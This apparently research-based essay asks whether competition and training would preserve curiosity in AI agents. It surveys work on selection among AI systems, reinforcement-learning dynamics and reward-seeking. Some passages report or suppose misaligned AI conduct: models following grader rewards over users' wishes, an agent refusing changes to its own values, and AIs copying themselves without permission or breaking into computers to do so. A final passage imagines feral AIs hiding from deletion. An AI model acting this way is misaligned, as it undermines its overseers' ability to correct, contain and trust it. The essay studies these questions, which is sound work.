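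Economists reached a similar explanation for human desires. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people would evolve motives that look irrational. They conclude, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, that an agent which fully understood the world would do strictly better if it wanted only to maximize its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding benefits from valuing intermediate steps such as eating and sex. Sorg illustrates the idea with people who still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. People could not always identify snakes correctly, so they evolved a fear that does not depend on their judgement.

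### Calculating what is worth knowing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge can be useful in ways nobody foresees. They argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that a value-of-information calculation could do curiosity's work without the feeling. In its usual form, the value is

$$VOI = \sum_a P(a)\,\max_x U(x \mid a)\;-\;\max_x \sum_a P(a)\,U(x \mid a)$$

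where $P(a)$ is the probability that the answer is $a$, and $U(x \mid a)$ is the utility of taking action $x$ if it is. The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the expected result of choosing without it. Suppose an expander must choose between a planet certain to yield 12 probes and another equally likely to yield 20 or none. Without a survey it should take the 12. With one, it gets 20 half the time and 12 the rest, an average of 16, so the survey is worth up to four probes.

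Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could explore without a specific benefit in mind and still value exploration only as a means. They are answering the objection that nobody can list every possible answer, since someone may dig at an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and find buried treasure. They reply that a mind could study past cases of this kind and form a general idea of information that turns out to be useful for non-obvious reasons. It might then decide always to investigate strange noises, but to dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort.

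Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well aimed. People were long satisfied with the idea that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students find the mathematics of lightning dull although it is far more useful. Our curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has not had time to adjust it. A mind that calculated what to investigate could change course as soon as the evidence changed. They compare adding a feeling of curiosity to such a mind with asking a chess grandmaster to become sentimental about pawns. A grandmaster already protects pawns when that helps to win, and an attachment to them would sometimes get in the way.

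The two kinds of explorer differ most when discoveries run out. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only paperclips. It would put a lot of resources into research at first, then less as improvements became harder to find, while using the best method it knew over and over. The human taste for novelty does not depend on such improvements. In a race, an expander could stop its research once the next discovery would gain it less than the resources needed to find it, and a surveyor that continued would fall behind from then on.

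Some simulated agents explore without being rewarded for it. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents only to maximize reward from their tasks. The agents learned to explore when their world had recurring patterns and they could remember past events. If either condition was missing, the exploration disappeared. This fits the worm experiments, in which a desire to visit neglected places helped an agent that could not remember where it had looked.

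### Whether competitors stay limited

Both sides can agree that a perfect reasoner would not need a built-in drive to explore. They disagree about real competitors, which will never reason perfectly. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that perfect rationality is an impossible standard and propose judging an agent by whether it runs the best program its hardware allows for its environment. If competition selects for such programs, curiosity valued for its own sake will survive only if the best program includes it.

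Agents' limits will probably last. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from the observation that an agent is part of its world, so the world always has more capacity than the agent. The agent may never learn a fixed best solution and may have to keep adapting. Rivalry should make this worse, because an expander that doubles its computing power can model its surroundings better, but the rivals in those surroundings may have doubled theirs too.

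But an agent can be tiny compared with the galaxy and still have all the memory a task requires. The worm-hunter failed because it lacked a record of a few recently checked corridors. A probe could easily store a list of every planet it had visited, and it could hire another system to do any planning it could not do, as the uploads do in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. A limited agent can also calculate roughly. The rule about noises and discoloured ground is a rough calculation, and the agent can drop it when it stops working.

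Selection is most likely to favor a built-in drive where the agent's own reasoning is likely to be wrong. In the formula above, a possibility that the agent assigns zero probability adds nothing to the value of looking, so a confidently mistaken agent may calculate that it has no reason to check. The curious worm-hunter had the same faulty model as the one that starved, but its desire to try neglected actions kept it moving whatever the model predicted. Schmidhuber's forecast of a galaxy full of curious AIs would be more plausible if serious mistakes of this kind were common.

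The starving worm-hunter is a poor stand-in for the mind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, though, because it acted as if its model were certainly true and never considered that looking around might improve it. A better reasoner would expect some of its beliefs to be wrong and set aside resources for checking them. It would have to estimate how often they are wrong from its past mistakes, which might mislead it in a new environment. A curiosity drive might also mislead it there, because selection can adjust a drive only to past environments. The drive is safer mainly because a bad argument cannot switch it off, though it would also persist when there was a good argument for stopping.

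### How much idle curiosity tuning would leave

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Carlsmith remarks that agents may gain a competitive advantage when they start to value useful things for their own sake, and that selection could favour this. He fears this pressure would lead towards locusts, but it could also make curiosity an end in itself, because knowledge is useful too. If an agent that loves growth is less likely to be distracted from growing, an agent that loves finding things out may be less likely to neglect useful research.

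Selection would favor only a limited amount of curiosity. In the boxes experiment, agents with more than the optimal amount played so much that they neglected to eat. Suppose a region is either rich, with ore on one planet in ten, or barren. A curious agent might lose interest and move on after surveying 30 planets without finding ore. It would wrongly abandon about 4% of rich regions and survey 30 useless planets in every barren one. But if 30 is the best place to stop, an expander would do the same. Even a sensible search includes fruitless surveys, so they do not show that an agent is more curious than expansion requires.

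A perfectly tuned agent could value exploration for its own sake and still never explore more than an expander would. Such tuning would remove the useless studies of the surveyor in the opening example, so the surveyor's kind of curiosity can persist only if the tuning is incomplete.

Evolution has left this adjustment incomplete in people because their world changed too fast. Digital agents would also meet new conditions, but their makers could adjust each new generation of copies. If selection alone makes the adjustment, a little excess curiosity could last for a long time, as the table of doublings showed for a 0.1% cut in growth. But an engineer who noticed the excess could remove it in a single update.

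An agent might object to losing its curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic drive to be curious might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. They also argue that a machine that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that values discovery as an end has a reason to refuse the replacement, because it would then make fewer of the discoveries it values. It would accept only if it cared more about something else that the saved resources could serve. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such a refusal when they say that the pressure for efficiency acts on AIs that do not already prefer the emotional way.

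An agent that refuses to replace its curiosity can still be outcompeted. Rivals that accepted the replacement would grow slightly faster, and rivals that never had the drive would have nothing to replace. If every agent could inspect and rewrite its own motives, curiosity for its own sake would last longest among agents that valued discovery above all else, but those agents would also fall furthest behind by keeping it.

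### Wanting without enjoying

Singh and colleagues say their results explain why evolution made exploring and playing pleasant. But the reward in their experiments is only a number. The agent in the boxes world is a table that lists how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and there is no reason to think it enjoys opening a box.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe human curiosity as several things that happen to go together. People feel an impulse to investigate, take pleasure in following it, and approve of that pleasure, so they see knowledge as worth having in itself. Each part needs its own machinery in the brain. Competition that favours the impulse will preserve the pleasure only if the pleasure also helps agents compete, or if engineers cannot build the impulse without it. Engineers can build skill without pleasure in at least some cases, such as the chess program Stockfish,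 which plays better than any human without being motivated by the enjoyment of winning.

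## Whether such selection acts on AI systems today

Companies already run many copies of AI models, build on the models that do well and retire the rest. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this resembles the selection that shrinks the surveyor's share.

### Wild selection or breeding

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the current debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expected this to favour selfish AIs that seek power. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or can return the favour. He doubted that either would hold between people and AIs that surpassed them at everything.

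In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most typical cases, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. AI engineers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival companies, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can make animals compete fiercely to reproduce and still end up with docile ones by selecting for docility.

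Their subject is selfishness, but the comparison also applies to curiosity. A breeder can preserve a trait that is no use to the animal, such as a poodle's fluffy coat. The surveyor's useless studies would likewise be safe as long as somebody with enough influence liked surveyors, but that person's taste could change.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the dispute. In their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone directing it. They think some current methods are moving towards the second kind. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version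 of it, and tests the result. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it need not first prove that a change will help.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide which agents reproduce, because people chose the programming problems used as tests. The example also shows that a population can explore without curious members. The program that picks and alters agents does the searching, and agents are kept if they write good code.

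Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that nobody controls this breeding centrally. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify models whose inner workings are public. Boudry answers that dogs had thousands of independent breeders too, and that their different tastes produced many breeds. If he is right, a curious breed of AI might survive even if only a few users keep choosing it.

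### What training spreads

Three pressures act on a language model's traits. Training makes a model give some kinds of answer more often, developers decide which models to keep, and users decide which ones to use.

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes several answers to a problem, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat the possible answers as a population and show that their traits obey the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

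$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows some trait, and $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the answers the model might give. $\omega$ is the factor by which one round of training changes an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait become more probable, and negative if less. The last term measures changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait. It is zero for traits visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

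Suppose a model makes an idle detour, such as reading about something unrelated, in 20% of its attempts at a task. Attempts with a detour succeed 40% of the time and the others 50%, and each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate. After one round, detours appear in 16.7% of attempts. After ten, they appear in fewer than 3%. If detours made no difference to success, the covariance would be zero and selection would not change how often they appear.

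A trait can also spread without causing success. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint from the user, and how often the hint was right varied between runs. The researchers then checked on 512 test questions whether changing one wrong hint to another changed the model's answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The researchers had never rewarded agreement with the user itself, but it had coincided with correct answers often enough to spread, which they call "trait hitchhiking".

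Curiosity could also spread by hitchhiking on another trait that training rewards. If the attempts with detours succeeded 60% of the time, perhaps because the model took more care in them, detours would rise from 20% of attempts to about 61% in ten rounds, even if the care produced all of the extra success. But hitchhiking offers no lasting protection, because once training also produced careful attempts without detours, these would do at least as well, and better if the detours used up time.

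Selection also requires that the trait already be present. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple model with 8,192 possible pairs of prompt and answer, and rewarded only the quality of the answers. A trait associated with good answers became more common and one associated with poor answers became less common, but a trait that no answer showed could not change in frequency.

### Strategies that work across environments

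Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does it.

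An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explain why. In each environment, the simulated learner either thinks about the reward or follows a habit that suits that environment. It improves faster at the approach it uses more, and it shifts toward the approach that scores better. What it learns in one environment also carries over to others, especially similar ones.

Suppose a model divides its training equally among 100 environments, and half of what it learns in each one about investigating unfamiliar things carries over to every other. Its skill at investigating then improves in any given environment as if it had done about 50% of its training there. A trick that works in only one environment gets just 1% of the training. If there were only one environment, the skill and the trick would get equal practice.

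In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if the learner very rarely seeks reward at first. Each tenfold cut in the starting frequency of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. This result assumes that thinking about reward gives the learner an advantage on average, and that the lessons learned this way carry over at least as well as those of the local habits. The model's assumptions are unrealistic, according to the post. For example, in the model, getting better at a task through habit does not improve the reward-seeking approach to the same task.

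The post notes that the same reasoning applies to other patterns of thought that help in enough environments. Checking an unfamiliar tool before relying on it is probably one of them, so varied training should favor instrumental exploration. Such training is less likely to preserve idle curiosity, because if detours lower the score in most environments, a model could lose the habit even where it did no harm. One commenter objects that the toy model leaves out the effort needed to learn and use each skill. Including that effort would make a general habit that did not raise the score even less likely to survive.

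Reward-seeking can also look like curiosity. A model might read every file in a project because it wants to understand the project, or because it expects a grader to reward thoroughness. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model behaves as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason: it doesn't cheat on a programming test because it decides that the grader would probably notice. A model that reads the files only to please a grader has no reason to continue once it believes that nobody will grade it.

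Evidence that training produces such models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect may therefore depend more on something about o3 or its training than on reinforcement learning in general.

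### Which motive gets the credit

Scores depend on what a model does, and the same action can have several motives. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a theory that describes motives as patterns of computation. In this theory, the patterns influence a model's actions, and selection increases or decreases their influence. In *Puria's Shortform*, a forum post about such theories, Puria (2026) adds that rewarding an action strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of the model's other motives in that situation.

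When a model gets a high score for investigating a strange result, training should strengthen whichever motive led it to investigate, whether that was interest in the result or a desire to score well. Puria warns that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which motive a change in training will strengthen. A developer could therefore reward thorough research for years and end up with a less curious model.

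The worm-hunting agents received their reward for novelty throughout their lives, but a language model usually stops receiving any reward when its training ends. Any goals it still has are learned, and they need not match the reward formula its developers used.

### How success narrows a search

Training can make a model explore less even when exploring does no harm. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) notes that learners that only exploit what already works tend to get stuck on solutions that are better than similar ones but not the best available. A small calculation shows how this can happen while a model improves at its task.

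Suppose a model uses method A on 60% of its attempts at a type of problem and method B on 10%, and gets the other 30% wrong. Both methods always give the right answer. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the strength $z_i$ of the model's tendency to choose option $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $p_i$ is how often the model chooses the option, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the model's average reward. A and B earn the same reward, but A gets six times the boost because the model tries it six times as often. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1% of attempts, the model uses A about 96% of the time and B about 3%.

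The model has improved at this problem, but it is now less likely to solve a related problem that requires B. The chance that ten attempts include B at least once was 65% before training and is about 25% afterwards.

Developers can counter this by rewarding novelty or variety. In the example, a bonus for right answers reached by the less common method would eventually lead the model to use A and B equally again, but it would not reward the model for investigating anything unrelated to the problem. A developer who adds such a bonus to get better answers has a reason to remove it when it stops helping, and the model could then lose its variety.

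### What developers and users keep

A developer that wanted an AI to value curiosity for its own sake could try to reward that trait directly. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning in realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the core result on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, and the traits also improved in subjects outside the training. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

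If the method worked for curiosity, a company could give a model that trait without waiting for competition to produce it. But a grader would have to recognize curiosity from the model's words and actions, so training might produce a model that asked many questions without caring about the answers, much as Bostrom's subsidy could pay expanders to fake their surveys. In a related point about safety, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders can judge increasingly complex AIs only by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for.

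Developers also compete with each other. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training recipes as a population in which more successful recipes leave more successors. A recipe can include later training on new kinds of task, but this helps only if those tasks fit the tests that decide which recipes survive. According to the paper, such training can improve a proxy while making the model worse at its real job.

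If training for curiosity slightly lowered test results, recipes that included it would lose out to recipes that didn't, as the surveyor does. A wealthy company could choose to accept the lower results and keep using such a recipe. Customers might also prefer a curious model, which would reverse the disadvantage.

Users and platforms also select among AI agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a customer who offers the next job to whichever copy of an AI completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off a copy for breaking a rule. The paper contrasts such human judgment with a sandbox, a closed test environment in which an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task. A person might enjoy an agent's digression about the history of a word and hire the agent again, but the scorer would give the digression no credit. Human judgment can therefore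 protect curiosity that pleases people, but agents that work mainly for other machines would lose this protection.

Even human judges might favour the wrong kind of curiosity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI to be useful and pleasing, which makes it submissive rather than competitive. Such an AI would investigate whatever interested its user. The paper's main worry is that these systems confirm people's unrealistic beliefs, so they might avoid discoveries their users would dislike. Customers who leave over a few poor results can also discourage useful exploration, as with the competing search engines.

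### An agent with nothing to do

Researchers could look for terminal curiosity in today's AI by giving an agent tools, time and no task. An agent that spent the day reading about the moons of Saturn might be following an interest of its own, but there are several other explanations.

The agent's text might be a prediction of what an idle mind would write. Boudry cites AI safety researcher Séb Krier's observation that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce text to match. An agent told it can do as it likes could similarly continue a familiar story about a free and curious mind. It might also be repeating research habits rewarded in training, or acting as if a grader were watching.

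An agent with no task also gives up nothing by reading, so its reading is weaker evidence than people's willingness to give up money to learn their lottery results early. A comparable test might let an agent earn computing time to use on work it cared about, then offer to trade the answer to an irrelevant question for some of that time. Accepting the trade would show that the agent had some reason to want the information. Researchers would still have to rule out that it was acting for an imagined grader, for instance by checking whether it kept accepting such trades when it believed that nobody would ever see its choices.

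A toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), instead removed the outside standard from training. A small language model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. Zhong ran this 60 times, with two wordings of the request for a reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet all 60 resulting models were somewhat different. One wrote about bliss, another produced strings of hyphenated words, and another said that its answer deserved full marks.

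These models had questions to answer, so they were not idle, but the spread of their results is a reason for caution about studies of idle agents. If small accidents of training can determine what a model does when nobody sets a standard, then we can learn little about what agents in general would do from one agent that reads about Saturn.

### From bred agents to independent ones

People still control most of the selection described here. They design the scores used in training, choose which models to release, assign agents their work and own the computers. The surveyor and the expander, by contrast, decide how many copies of themselves to make and keep whatever they gain. Evidence about today's systems therefore applies to such agents only by analogy.

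The analogy would be closer if AIs reproduced without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they make uncontrolled evolution possible. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says that AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to measure how close a system is to such evolution, assessing the whole set-up around a model as well as the model itself.

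Boudry doubts that current methods are close to this point, but he finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually "go feral" through accident or malice. A commenter on his essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AIs would similarly start with whatever curiosity people had bred into them.

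Selection would then start to act on it. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that attempts to wipe out feral AIs would favour those best at hiding. Suppose defenders find and delete 10% of the incurious copies each week, and 12% of the curious ones because their extra searches attract attention. If both kinds copy themselves equally fast, the ratio of curious to incurious copies falls by more than two thirds in a year.
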